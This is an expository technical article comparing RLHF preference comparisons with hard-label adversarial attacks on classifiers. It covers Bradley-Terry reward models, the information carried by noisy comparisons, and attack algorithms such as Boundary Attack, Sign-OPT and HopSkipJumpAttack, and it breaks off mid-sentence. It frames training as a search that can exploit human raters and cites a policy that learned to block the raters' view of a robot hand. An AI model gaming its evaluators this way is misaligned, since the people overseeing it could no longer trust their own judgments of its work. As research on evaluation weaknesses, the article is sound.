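# Pairwise preference comparisons as hard-label queries to human judgment

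## Preference comparisons, hard-label attacks and the analogy between them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training AI models, chiefly language models, to produce outputs that people prefer. It usually relies on pairwise comparisons, in which a person, called a rater, picks the better of two outputs. Each answer is one bit, with no score. A hard-label attack is a method of fooling a classifier, such as a program that names the object in a photograph. The attacker sees only the classifier's final decisions and uses a long series of them to find an input that the classifier gets wrong.

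Hard-label attacks and training on preference comparisons both search by querying a judge whose workings are hidden. Each query returns a very short answer, which is used to choose what to try next. Hard-label attacks can find inputs that a classifier gets wrong from one-bit answers alone, so training on comparisons might likewise find responses that raters misjudge, and a model could win more approval without getting any better.

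### How models learn from comparisons

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credit a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues with popularizing the standard form of RLHF, which has three steps: collecting feedback, fitting a reward model and optimizing the policy. The policy is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. With language models, developers usually start with a network already trained on large amounts of text and fine-tune it on good answers written by people.

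The policy then produces two or more answers to the same prompt, and raters compare them. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback, in which the prompt asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that the user should check. The rater preferred the second answer. Developers cannot tell from this one bit whether the rater preferred it for the correct name, the careful tone or simply the greater length. They accept this limitation because comparing two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one.

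Next comes the reward model, a network that learns to predict the raters' comparisons and then scores new outputs. Developers often build it from a pretrained language model, replacing the last layer with one that puts out a single number. To get from picks to numbers they need an assumption about how the two relate, and the standard one is the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that an unobserved approval function f measures how strongly raters favor each output, and that the chance of preferring output A to output B is

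P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(f(A) − f(B)))).

Suppose f(A) = 2 and f(B) = 1. The gap is 1, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73, so A should win roughly 73 comparisons in 100. A gap of 3 raises that to about 95, and a gap of zero makes A and B equally likely to win. Approvals of 12 and 11 would also give 73, since only the difference enters the formula. Fitting the reward model means choosing the parameters that make the recorded comparisons most probable.

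In the last step, the policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point. It grows with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

Some methods, of which direct preference optimization is the best known, leave out the reward model. If a policy π is optimal under the penalized objective, the approval of an output y equals τ log(π(y) / π₀(y)) plus a constant, where π₀ is the starting policy and τ is the strength of the penalty. The constant is the same for every output to a given prompt, so it cancels when one approval is subtracted from another. The log-ratio term can therefore replace the scores in the Bradley-Terry formula, and developers can train the policy directly on the comparisons.

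Both versions usually run for several rounds. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), production teams keep updating the preference data, the prompts and the reward models. Raters in later rounds may therefore judge outputs from a policy that their own earlier answers helped shape.

### How attackers fool classifiers

An adversarial example, in the usual sense, is an input designed to make a model err. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) uses the standard illustration, in which a small, calculated change to a photograph of a panda makes a classifier label it a gibbon with high confidence.

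OpenAI's definition of an adversarial example includes the attacker's intention, but usage varies, and Goodfellow (2018), who coined the term, acknowledges that the field has no standard definition. The formal definitions leave out intention. Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, require only an input x that is close to an original x₀ and gets a different label. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, go further and count any input that meets the search's criterion as adversarial, even if a person would find the classifier's decision sensible.

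Attackers have different amounts of access to a model. An attacker with the whole network can compute its gradient, which gives the direction of change to the input that most increases the wrong label's score. If the model returns scores, say 99.9% airplane and 0.1% cat, an attacker can estimate that direction by changing the image slightly and seeing how the scores change. The most restricted attacker sees only the word "airplane". *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) describes this hard-label setting as researchers now use it, in which the attacker can send inputs, called queries, to the model, for instance through an online service, and receives the top label for each, but has no access to the architecture, parameters, gradients or probabilities.

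A model's decisions alone once seemed to give an attacker too little information. When Brendel and colleagues wrote, no effective decision-only attack existed for deep networks on ImageNet, a large collection of natural photographs. If an attacker slightly alters a picture of an airplane, the label is still "airplane", so the small changes that guide an attack using scores don't show which direction to move. Cheng and colleagues described the attacker's objective as a step function, flat almost everywhere with sudden jumps, and judged direct search over it "almost impossible" in so many dimensions. An attacker could always push an image in a random direction until the label flipped, but this took visible changes, orders of magnitude larger than other attacks needed.

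OpenAI used a thought experiment to argue that hiding a classifier's scores does not protect it from attack. Every image that fooled the classifier still does, and the attacker only has less information for finding such images. An attacker can also recover the missing gradient by training a substitute, a smooth model fitted to the target's labels, and then attacking the substitute. Images that fool the substitute very often fool the target too.

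By the end of that year, Brendel and colleagues had an attack that needed no substitute model and rivaled the best gradient-based attacks. Cheng and colleagues soon followed with one that used fewer queries. Both attacks exploit the decision boundary, the only place where a small change to the input flips the label.

### The rater as target

The analogy puts the rater in the classifier's place and the training loop in the attacker's.

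| | Hard-label attack | Preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Target | A classifier | A rater |
| Searcher | The attack algorithm | The training loop |
| Query | Which class is this input? | Which of these two outputs is better? |
| Hidden quantity | The margin between class scores | The approval function f |
| Answer | The sign of the margin | The sign of a difference in f, with errors |
| Harmful find | An input with the wrong label | An output that raters favor beyond its quality |

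The analogy is closest in the hidden quantity behind each answer. A classifier's label depends on a margin, the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other, and the attacker learns only whether that margin is positive. A comparison likewise gives the training loop only the sign of f(A) − f(B), and a real rater sometimes gets that sign wrong. If B is fixed and A varies, the rater is a two-class classifier with a boundary where f(A) = f(B).

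Preference comparisons are easier to use than hard labels in one respect. A classifier's label stays the same over wide regions of input space, while a comparison between two slightly different outputs can show which direction of change increases approval at any point. However, raters answer close comparisons almost at random.

Training with a reward model most closely resembles the attack that uses a substitute model. Developers fit a smooth reward model to the raters' answers and optimize the policy mostly against it.

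The counterpart of a successful attack is exploitation, a gain in raters' approval without a gain in the quality they are meant to judge. It can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose approval is the sum of real quality and some irrelevant charm, which vary independently and to the same extent across a policy's outputs. If we select the outputs with the highest approval, charm will account for half of their advantage on average. The selection rule doesn't refer to charm, but it favors charm because charm raises approval.

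Casper and colleagues describe a case in which raters watched flat renderings of a robotic hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The policy learned to move the hand between the raters' viewpoint and the object instead of toward the object, because the two looked alike in a flat image. They class the general problem, that people can be misled and their evaluations gamed, as a fundamental limitation of RLHF, meaning that developers cannot fully remove it while still using the method.

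In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), the AI safety research organization FAR AI made a similar point about overseers of all kinds: a helper that supplies another system's training signal is more exposed to exploitation than one whose output has little to do with the training objective. The adversary, according to the post, may be only "a relatively stupid optimization process like SGD" (stochastic gradient descent, the standard method for adjusting a network's weights).

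### The link in the literature

The idea that an algorithm can query a person is older than RLHF for language models. In *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012) studied how to find the minimum of a function without access to its gradient. They introduced a comparison oracle, a mathematical model of a judge that reports, perhaps with errors, which of two points has the higher function value. They were motivated partly by paired judgments from people, such as those made during a fitting for prescription lenses or a hearing aid, when the specialist repeatedly asks "better or worse?" to tune the settings for each customer.

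Later papers in the same line discuss RLHF explicitly. Tang, Rybin and Chang (2023), in *Zeroth-Order Optimization Meets Human Feedback*, treat human judges as a function that an algorithm can observe only through rankings. In their demonstration, the image generator Stable Diffusion made several pictures from slightly different starting points, people ranked them, and the algorithm moved the starting point in the direction the rankings favored, without using a reward model. Chen, Scheinberg and Xiong (2026), in *First-Order Information from Noisy Comparison Oracles*, bring the Bradley-Terry model into the same theory as an oracle whose reliability rises smoothly with the gap between two values, and give language model fine-tuning as an application.

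These papers treat f as the thing worth optimizing, so an algorithm succeeds if it reaches the best value of f. None of them is about fooling anyone. But if f is raters' approval, and approval differs from quality, the same algorithm with the same guarantee becomes a way to exploit that difference.

Researchers who study attacks have also noticed the connection. In *PopSkipJump*, Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021) observe that decision-based attacks can work on anything that an attacker can query often enough, "in principle, even humans". They also list noisy human answers among the things that a classifier with random outputs could represent. However, they ran their experiments on image classifiers. Their remark about humans reflects how little such attacks assume about a target, but leaves open whether anyone could feasibly ask people enough questions.

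Query complexity is the number of queries a search needs to reach a stated goal, given the dimension of the space, the accuracy required and the noise in the answers. In *Near-Optimal Smooth Convex Optimization with a Comparison Oracle*, Richtárik and Mahran (2026) proved that one bit per query does as well as exact function values for minimizing smooth convex functions, up to logarithmic factors. In that well-behaved setting, then, limiting feedback to one bit per query offers almost no protection against a search. Human raters are noisier than that oracle and cost far more per answer, and there is no reason to think that human approval is convex. The result therefore doesn't settle whether one-bit feedback limits how far a policy can exploit the people who judge it, or by how much.

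## What one preference judgment reveals

A hard label and a preference comparison are both the sign of a hidden number. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, write S(x) for the classifier's margin with its sign reversed, so the attacker sees only

φ(x) = sign(S(x)),

which is +1 if the input x fools the classifier and −1 if it does not. Suppose the classifier scores a picture at 0.6 for airplane and 0.3 for cat, with nothing else higher. Then S = −0.3 and the attacker sees −1. Scores of 0.99 and 0.01 would also have given −1.

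If a rater makes no errors, their comparison of outputs x and y is

sign(f(x) − f(y)),

which is +1 if the rater prefers x. The label depends on one input and the comparison on two, and this is the only formal difference between them.

### Turning comparisons into labels and back

With one output r fixed as a reference, every other output x has the label sign(f(x) − f(r)), which means "better than r" or "worse than r". The decision boundary is the set of outputs exactly as good as r. Scheinberg and Xiong (2026), in *Function-free Optimization via Comparison Oracles*, call this boundary a preference level set and define it from the comparisons alone, without assuming that a function f determines them.

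A classifier's decision boundary is fixed, whereas a rater has a boundary through every output, and the searcher chooses which one to use by choosing the reference. If the rater's preferences are transitive, any output that beats a good reference also beats a poor one. A search can therefore make each better output it finds the new reference and look for one that beats it.

Comparing r with a point close to it shows roughly which way approval rises. Suppose that outputs are points in a space of d dimensions, as images are. (Text fits this picture only through some numerical encoding.) Let n be the direction in which approval rises fastest at r, and let the rater compare r with r + hu, a step of length h in direction u. If the new point wins, then by a result of Scheinberg and Xiong

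n · u ≥ −h / (2ρ),

where ρ measures how flat the boundary is near r. It is the radius of the largest pair of balls that can touch the boundary at r, one from each side, without crossing it. For a very short step the right-hand side is almost zero, so n must lie within about 90 degrees of u. One exact answer thus rules out about half of all possible directions of improvement.

An attacker who sees only labels can still use them to make comparisons. For an original image x₀, let g(θ) be the distance from x₀ to the decision boundary in direction θ. The attacker wants the direction with the smallest g, because it gives the least visible change. Cheng, Singh and colleagues (2019) showed in *Sign-OPT* that an attacker who knows g(θ) needs only one query to find out whether a nearby direction θ′ is better. The attacker moves the same distance from x₀ along θ′ and asks for the label. Suppose x₀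 is labeled "airplane" and g(θ) is 3.0. If the image 3.0 away along θ′ is labeled "cat", the boundary is closer in that direction, and if it is still labeled "airplane", the boundary is farther away. The label therefore gives the sign of g(θ′) − g(θ), which is the same kind of comparison a rater makes, but of distance rather than approval.

The query ranks the two directions only if it is made at the right distance from x₀. Much closer, both directions would probably give "airplane", and much farther away, both might give "cat". Finding g(θ) in the first place takes a binary search of tens of queries. *ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) avoids most of this search by looking for any shared distance at which one direction fools the classifier and the other does not.

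An algorithm designed for either comparisons or hard labels can run on the other. Converting a comparison into a label takes no extra work, but the attacker must locate the boundary before converting a label into a comparison.

### What the bit leaves out

Suppose one rater's approval of three answers is 1, 2 and 3, and another's is 1, 2 and 1,000. If neither makes errors, they give the same reply to every comparison. Scheinberg and Xiong proved that two functions produce identical exact comparisons if and only if one is a strictly increasing transformation of the other, meaning a rescaling that keeps the order. An algorithm that uses only comparisons will make the same comparisons and visit the same points on two such functions. They illustrate this with three functions whose graphs look very different: one is convex, one is nonconvex and one has a sudden jump. All three rise with distance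 from the origin, so no number of comparisons could distinguish them.

The direction of improvement survives the rescaling. If T is an increasing, differentiable transformation, the chain rule gives

∇T(f(x)) = T′(f(x)) ∇f(x).

Wherever T′ is positive, the gradient changes length but keeps its direction. The change in length was an obstacle for Richtárik and Mahran because standard fast optimization methods use the gradient's length to set the length of each step. Their comparison method uses only the gradient's direction and sets the step length by comparing points along a line.

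For a single prompt, not knowing the size of each preference does little harm to a search for the response that raters like best, or the one that misleads them most effectively, because the output with the highest f also has the highest T(f).

The size of a preference matters when a policy must do worse on one prompt to do better on another. Raters compare answers to the same prompt, so rescaling the values of the answers differently for each prompt would leave the comparisons unchanged. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives an example with three prompts. Model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one of them, an improvement worth 100 units. Model B is better on the other two by 0.2 units each. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, and the data do not show that A is far more valuable. Whitfill and Slocum proved that no algorithm restricted to such data can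 always pick the most preferred model from those available. They also found that 27% of the validation prompts they tracked in one training run with direct preference optimization ended with a higher loss than at the start, so training was trading some prompts against others without data on how much each was worth.

Better data of the same kind would not solve this. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) assumes unlimited, error-free comparisons collected during training. It treats a pretrained model as a set of m strategies for answering, and training as learning which strategy to use for which prompt. If there are far more prompts than the model can tell apart, then for every training algorithm, there is some measure of usefulness on which the trained model falls short of the best achievable one by a factor of at least the order of √m. This is a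 worst-case result, and the gap may be smaller on ordinary tasks.

Cautious strategies are most at risk. A strategy that loses narrowly on nine prompts and prevents a disaster on the tenth wins only one comparison in ten. Zhao and colleagues suspect that backtracking, in which a model stops to recheck and revise its own reasoning, suffers in this way. For each of 50 reasoning questions, they found two correct answers, one with backtracking and one without. Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human rater, preferred the direct answer in a substantial majority of cases. The experiment did not involve people, but they would plausibly also pick the shorter of two correct answers. A little information about the size of the difference between answers would help a great deal. In the same theoretical setting, on the order of (log m)² numerical ratings are enough to keep the shortfall within a constant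 factor.

### What errors give back

Raters who make errors can reveal more about the size of their preferences than raters who never do. If p is the chance that a rater prefers A to B, solving the Bradley-Terry formula for the gap in approval gives

f(A) − f(B) = log(p / (1 − p)).

The right-hand side is the log-odds of the preference. If A wins 70 of 100 repeated comparisons, the estimated gap is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If it wins 95, the estimated gap is about 2.94. A rater without errors would have chosen A all 100 times in both cases. Rescaling f now changes how often A wins, since doubling every approval value would raise the 70% to about 84%.

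*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proved a general version of this for tasks with many steps. Comparisons with Bradley-Terry errors leave less doubt about the underlying reward than error-free comparisons. According to the paper, this result relies heavily on the exact form of the errors and on infinite data.

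Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, built an algorithm on the same idea. It compares a new output many times with one fixed reference, averages the answers and converts the average into a difference in reward, which an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can use. It does this only where the reward functions that still fit the data disagree about the new output, to save the raters' time. The conversion requires the link function, the curve that turns a gap in approval into a probability, which is the logistic function in the Bradley-Terry model. Wang and colleagues showed that if the link is unknown, or is a pure step from 0 to 1, the best policy can be impossible to identify.

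When the link is unknown, the same preference data can support opposite choices between policies. Suppose raters prefer A to B 70% of the time, B to C 80% of the time and A to C 90.3% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, the approval gaps are 0.85, 1.39 and 2.23. Another increasing link could give gaps of 1.0, 1.2 and 2.2. In both cases the first two gaps add up to the third, allowing for rounding. One policy always produces B, and another produces A 58% of the time and C otherwise. If C's approval is set at zero, the first policy scores higher under Bradley-Terry, with 1.39 against an average of 1.30 for the mixture. Under the other link the mixture scores higher, with 1.28 against 1.20.

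There are good reasons to doubt that real comparisons show how much better one answer is than another. Whitfill and Slocum point out that preference datasets usually compare any two answers only once. One comparison is not enough to estimate a frequency. A reward model can pool similar pairs, but it then learns a frequency for the group, not for each pair. Even a perfectly measured frequency might mislead. Nearly everyone will prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with it, and safe medical advice to dangerous advice. Both frequencies are close to 100%, so Bradley-Terry treats the two improvements as about equally large.

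Whitfill and Slocum also asked five labelers how much they would pay for the better answer in each of more than 25,000 pairs. The amounts clustered more tightly than Bradley-Terry implies, with fewer extreme values. A model trained on the amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than one trained only on the choices. The test favors the first model because it was trained on the same kind of number it had to predict, but the second would have done better if the choices had already contained the strength of each preference.

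The form of the errors matters even among models similar to the standard one. Zhao and colleagues considered a version in which the chance of choosing A is u(A) / (u(A) + u(B)), where u is usefulness. Doubling both values leaves this chance unchanged, so the comparisons again don't reveal differences in scale between prompts, and training can still end far from the best model. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) starts from the same concern, that real comparisons may violate Bradley-Terry, which would make the meaning of the fitted scores unclear.

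### How many bits an answer carries

An exact answer to a two-way question carries at most one bit of information, and the full bit only if both answers were equally likely beforehand. If the searcher was already 90% sure that A would win, the answer adds about 0.47 bit on average.

An answer with errors carries less. Let A and B be equally likely to be the better output, and let the rater be right with probability p. Before the answer, the uncertainty about which is better is one bit. Afterwards the searcher believes in the rater's choice with probability p, and the uncertainty that remains is the binary entropy

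h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

For p = 0.7, the first term is 0.7 × 0.515 = 0.360 and the second is 0.3 × 1.737 = 0.521. Their sum, h(0.7), is about 0.88, so the answer supplies about 1 − 0.88 = 0.12 bit. The table repeats this calculation for other error rates and gives the approval gap that would produce each one under Bradley-Terry.

| Chance that the answer is right | Gap in f | Bits about which output is better |
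|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 0.12 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.28 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.53 |

The quantity 1 − h(p) is the capacity of a binary symmetric channel, a line that flips each bit with a fixed probability. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) uses this capacity to set the natural target for the number of questions in a search with unreliable answers. *Noisy Sorting Capacity* (2022) gives the established result that about log₂ n / (1 − h(p)) answers are necessary and sufficient, on average, to find one position among n. With 1,024 positions, a search would take 10 questions if every answer were correct and about 84 if answers were right 70% of the time.

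The 0.12 bit measures only information about which output is better. If the searcher doesn't know how reliable the answers about this pair are, the answers also give a little information about their reliability, and hence about the size of the gap.

A choice that conveys only a few bits can still produce a large improvement. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) makes this point about choosing the best of several training runs. Picking one of eight runs conveys at most three bits, but a single bit is enough to choose between a perfect candidate and a poor one. The size of the improvement depends on how different the candidates are.

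### Where the translation fails

A classifier makes a mistake when its answer differs from the true label. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) keeps the usual definition of adversarial examples in terms of such mistakes. If they were instead defined as inputs on which a model disagrees with human judgment, adversarial examples for humans would be impossible by definition. Some tasks, such as deciding whether a number is prime, have a right answer that hurried people may well miss. The true label is harder to establish for an altered photograph, which no longer shows a real scene. Elsayed and colleagues used the label people had given the unaltered picture and assumed that their small changes did not affect it.

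A preference has no correct label to check it against. People can hardly be wrong about which of two answers they prefer, and although they can be wrong about which is more accurate, the comparison itself doesn't contain the correct reply. Identifying exploitation therefore requires a second function, q, for quality. Exploitation has occurred when f(A) is greater than f(B) but q(A) is not greater than q(B). Evidence about q has to come from outside the comparison, for example from running code or from an expert with more time.

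For some features, researchers can borrow a label as Elsayed and colleagues did. If a researcher changes only the formatting of an answer and raters consistently judge the altered copy more accurate than the original, the raters are making an error. But this works only for changes that everybody agrees are irrelevant to quality.

The Bradley-Terry model treats rater errors as random. If a rater is right relative to f 70% of the time, the other 30% of answers are random errors, and a majority vote over many repeated answers removes them. The vote doesn't correct a difference between f and q. If raters tend to mistake confidence for accuracy, asking more raters only measures that mistake more precisely.

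The two searches also have different goals and different starting points. Chen and colleagues write the attack as

minimize d(x, x₀) subject to φ(x) = 1,

where d is the distance between the altered image x and the original x₀. Their attack starts from an image already on the wrong side of the boundary. To have an airplane classified as a cat, the attacker can start with any photograph of a cat. The classifier is right about that photograph, and the error appears only as the attacker moves it toward the airplane while keeping the label "cat". An attacker who stops early still has an image with the desired label, so Cheng and colleagues judged Sign-OPT mainly by how much distortion remained after a given number of queries.

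Preference training maximizes approval and has no original output to get close to. An attack minimizes the distance d, whereas the nearest equivalent in training, the Kullback-Leibler penalty, only restrains the search for approval. Training starts from the policy's ordinary outputs, usually without any response known to mislead raters, and if it comes across one, the comparison doesn't show that the raters were misled. The query counts in attack papers mostly cover the queries used to make a known success less visible, so they leave out those needed to find a response that misleads raters.

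## How hard-label attacks work with one bit per query

A color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, and a hard-label attacker can change all of them. The first attacks to work at this scale using only labels start from an image that already has the wrong label and keep their queries close to the decision boundary. They differ mainly in how they use the returned labels. Boundary Attack uses each one to accept or reject a single step, while OPT, Sign-OPT and HopSkipJumpAttack combine many to estimate the best direction.

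### Boundary Attack

If any wrong label will do, Brendel and colleagues fill an image with random pixels and try again until the classifier gives a label other than the original's. If they want a particular wrong label, they start with an image that the classifier already puts in that class. The attack then repeats these steps:

1. Draw random noise and scale it to a small fraction δ of the current distance from the original.
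2. Add the noise, pull the result back to the same distance from the original, and query the classifier. This is a sideways step.
3. If the label is still wrong, move a small fraction ε of the distance toward the original and query again.
4. Keep the new image if its label is still wrong. Otherwise go back to the previous one.

The attack adjusts both step sizes as it runs. A smooth boundary is nearly flat at small scales, so about half of all short sideways steps from a point on it should end on the wrong-label side. If far fewer do, the boundary bends noticeably within one step, and the attack reduces the sideways step size δ. If half or more do, it increases δ. It adjusts ε, the size of the moves toward the original, in the same way based on their success rate, and it has converged when ε approaches zero.

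Brendel and colleagues compared the results with three attacks that have full access to the network. The fast gradient sign method takes one step based on the signs of the gradient. DeepFool repeatedly treats the network as linear and steps to the nearest boundary. The Carlini and Wagner attack runs a long gradient-based optimization. For each of 250 ImageNet images, the researchers averaged the squared change across all pixel values. The table gives the median across images, in units of 10⁻⁷.

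| Attack | What the attacker sees | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | Gradients | 10 | 10 | 9.7 |
| Carlini and Wagner | Gradients | 5.7 | 2.2 | 0.76 |
| DeepFool | Gradients | 1.9 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Boundary Attack | Labels only | 2.9 | 1.0 | 0.65 |

Boundary Attack came second on all three networks. Its result for ResNet-50 corresponds to a typical change of about 0.0003 per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1, which is too small to see.

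The attack needed many more queries to do this than attacks that use gradients. On ResNet-50 it used an average of 1.2 million predictions per image over 20 images. Carlini and Wagner's attack used 16,000 predictions and as many gradient computations, and DeepFool used 7 predictions and 37 gradients. Most of the 1.2 million queries went into shrinking changes that were already hard to see. In one example, the attack started from a photograph of a Dalmatian and moved toward one of a tiger cat. After about 10,000 queries, people would see a cat and no trace of the dog, but the network still classified the image as a Dalmatian.

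Boundary Attack uses many of its queries on steps that it rejects. After each rejection, it goes back and draws new noise, even though the rejected step gives some information about where the boundary lies.

### Searching over directions: OPT, Sign-OPT and ADBA

Cheng and colleagues replaced the random walk with ordinary optimization. Their attack, OPT, minimizes g(θ), the distance to the boundary in direction θ. Unlike the label, g usually varies continuously, so an attacker can follow its slope downhill. To measure g in a new direction, the attacker moves outward in equal steps until the label changes, then finds the boundary by binary search.

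To estimate the slope, OPT nudges θ slightly along a random vector u and measures g again. The estimate is

[(g(θ + βu) − g(θ)) / β] u,

with β set to 0.005. Suppose g(θ) is 3.000 and the nudge reduces it to 2.990. The slope along u is then −0.010 / 0.005 = −2, so the attacker should turn θ toward u. One random vector gives a very noisy estimate, and Cheng and colleagues average 20 of them before each move.

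Measuring g this often takes many queries, so OPT needed only slightly fewer than the random walk. On ImageNet images and a ResNet-50 network, OPT reached an average L2 distance of 3.11 from the original after 237,342 queries, while Boundary Attack reached 3.77 after 260,797. The L2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. Within 30,000 queries, OPT also worked on a classifier made of decision trees, which has no gradient.

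Sign-OPT keeps the same objective and drops the size of the slope. As the comparison of hard labels with preferences showed, one query at distance g(θ) is enough to tell whether a nearby direction is better. Cheng and colleagues therefore use

sign(g(θ + εu) − g(θ)) u

for each random vector u, where ε is now the size of the nudge, and add up the results. With 200 random vectors, a typical number, the estimate takes 200 queries, plus a few more to choose a step length and measure g once in the new direction. A vector that shortens the distance greatly counts no more than one that barely shortens it, but over many vectors these differences largely average out. Cheng and colleagues also tried a more careful method, which looks for a single slope consistent with all the signs at once, and found that it performed about as well as the plain sum. They report that Sign-OPT needed 5 to 10 times fewer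 queries than the best earlier attacks.

Some later attacks don't use slopes. RayS, from 2020, changes every pixel value by the same amount, up or down, so a direction is a list of plus and minus signs. It flips the signs in one block of the image, keeps the flip if the boundary gets closer, and moves on to smaller and smaller blocks. Attacks of this kind limit the L∞ distance, the largest change to any single pixel value.

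RayS uses about 10 queries on the binary search for each candidate direction. ADBA tries two candidates at a shared distance and needs about four queries to compare them. Wang and colleagues explain that an attempt settles the comparison only if exactly one direction fools the classifier. If the attacker picks the distance so that each direction has a one-half chance of succeeding, and the two outcomes are independent, exactly one succeeds with probability 2 × ½ × ½ = ½. Each attempt takes two queries, so the attacker needs two attempts, or four queries, on average. In their experiments, a comparison took between 3.4 and 3.9 queries. With a limit of 10,000 queries and a largest allowed change of 0.05 per pixel value, this version of ADBA fooled ResNet-50 on 99.3% of 1,000 ImageNet images, with a median of 273 queries. RayS fooled it on 98.8%, with a median of 721, and Sign-OPT on only 22.5%.

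### HopSkipJumpAttack

HopSkipJumpAttack, by Chen and colleagues, returns to Boundary Attack's picture of an image moving along the boundary, but it learns from failed steps as well as successful ones. Each round begins with a binary search along the line between the current wrong-label image and the original, which ends at a point x_t almost on the boundary. The attacker then queries B slightly altered copies of x_t and computes

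(1/B) Σ φ(x_t + δu_b) u_b,

where u₁ to u_B are random directions of length 1, δ is now the size of the alteration, and φ is, as before, +1 for a wrong label and −1 otherwise. The result estimates the direction in which the reversed margin S rises fastest. A label of +1 adds u to the sum. A label of −1 adds the opposite of u, because if one direction leads out of the wrong-label region, the opposite direction leads further in. The parts of the random vectors that run along the boundary tend to cancel, and the parts that point across it add up.

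Finally, the attacker steps from x_t in the estimated direction. In round t, the attacker first tries a step whose length is the distance from x_t to the original divided by √t, then halves it until the label at the new point is wrong. The next binary search starts from that point.

A toy image with two pixel values, x₁ and x₂, illustrates a full round. Suppose the classifier errs whenever x₁ + 2x₂ is greater than 1.2, a rule the attacker doesn't know. The original image is (0.1, 0.4), which gives 0.9, so the classifier labels it correctly. The attacker starts from (0.9, 0.4), which the classifier mislabels, and a binary search between the two finds the boundary at (0.4, 0.4), 0.3 from the original. Five queries with δ = 0.1 then give the following labels.

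| Direction u | Image queried | x₁ + 2x₂ (hidden) | Label φ | φu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.50, 0.40) | 1.30 | +1 | (1, 0) |
| (0.6, −0.8) | (0.46, 0.32) | 1.10 | −1 | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| (−0.8, 0.6) | (0.32, 0.46) | 1.24 | +1 | (−0.8, 0.6) |
| (−0.6, −0.8) | (0.34, 0.32) | 0.98 | −1 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| (0.8, 0.6) | (0.48, 0.46) | 1.40 | +1 | (0.8, 0.6) |

The last column averages (0.2, 0.56). The true direction is (1, 2), so the estimate is about 7 degrees off. A step of length 0.3 in the estimated direction leads to (0.50, 0.68), and a binary search back toward the original reaches the boundary at (0.22, 0.49). In one round, the distance from the original has fallen from 0.30 to 0.15, and the smallest possible distance is 0.13.

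The boundary in this example is a straight line, so every label agrees with the gradient. A real boundary curves, and a copy altered in a direction almost parallel to it can end up on the unexpected side. Chen and colleagues proved a limit on the resulting bias. If the estimator's expected value makes an angle α with the true gradient ∇S, then

cos α ≥ 1 − 9L²δ²d² / (8‖∇S‖²),

where d is the number of dimensions, L limits how quickly the gradient changes from place to place, and ‖∇S‖ is the steepness of the margin at x_t. If Lδd/‖∇S‖ is 0.1, for instance, the cosine is at least 0.989 and the angle at most about 9 degrees. As δ shrinks to zero, the bias vanishes.

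In two dimensions, few random directions are nearly parallel to the boundary, but in 150,000 dimensions almost all are, so even slight curvature can flip many labels. This is why the bound depends on the dimension, and why Chen and colleagues make δ proportional to 1/d. With such small alterations, x_t has to be extremely close to the boundary, or all the copies would get the same label and their average would contain no information about the direction. A binary search reaches the necessary precision in few queries, because each one halves the remaining error.

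The bound applies only to the expected value. An estimate from a finite batch has random scatter, so the attack starts with 100 queries per estimate and uses more in later rounds. Chen and colleagues also subtract the average label from every label before summing, which reduces the scatter when most copies fall on the same side.

The same estimator would work on a rater who made no errors. The rater's answer to "is the altered output better than the current one?" would replace φ, and the search for the boundary would be unnecessary.

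Chen and colleagues compared the attacks on 100 ImageNet images and a ResNet-50 network. After 1,000 queries, HopSkipJumpAttack had a median L2 distance of 9.75, against 33.60 for OPT and 36.86 for Boundary Attack. Targeted attacks, which must force one particular wrong label, were much harder. All three methods still had median distances above 70 after 1,000 queries. After 20,000, HopSkipJumpAttack's median was 10.95, compared with 0.84 when any wrong label would do. A targeted attack has a smaller region of images to reach, and its search starts from an unrelated photograph.

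### Why searching fewer dimensions saves queries

Blind guessing is impractical in so many dimensions. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* includes a formula for an attacker who draws random patterns of plus and minus signs, looking for one that resembles the gradient. For CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures with 3,072 values each, the attacker would need about 1.5 × 10¹³ draws for an even chance of reaching a cosine of just 0.1 with the gradient, if the formula's unknown constant is 1.

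Averaging labels is far more efficient, but the number of dimensions still matters. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, analyzed an estimate made from the signs along q random directions at right angles to each other. The square of the cosine between this estimate and the true gradient is, on average,

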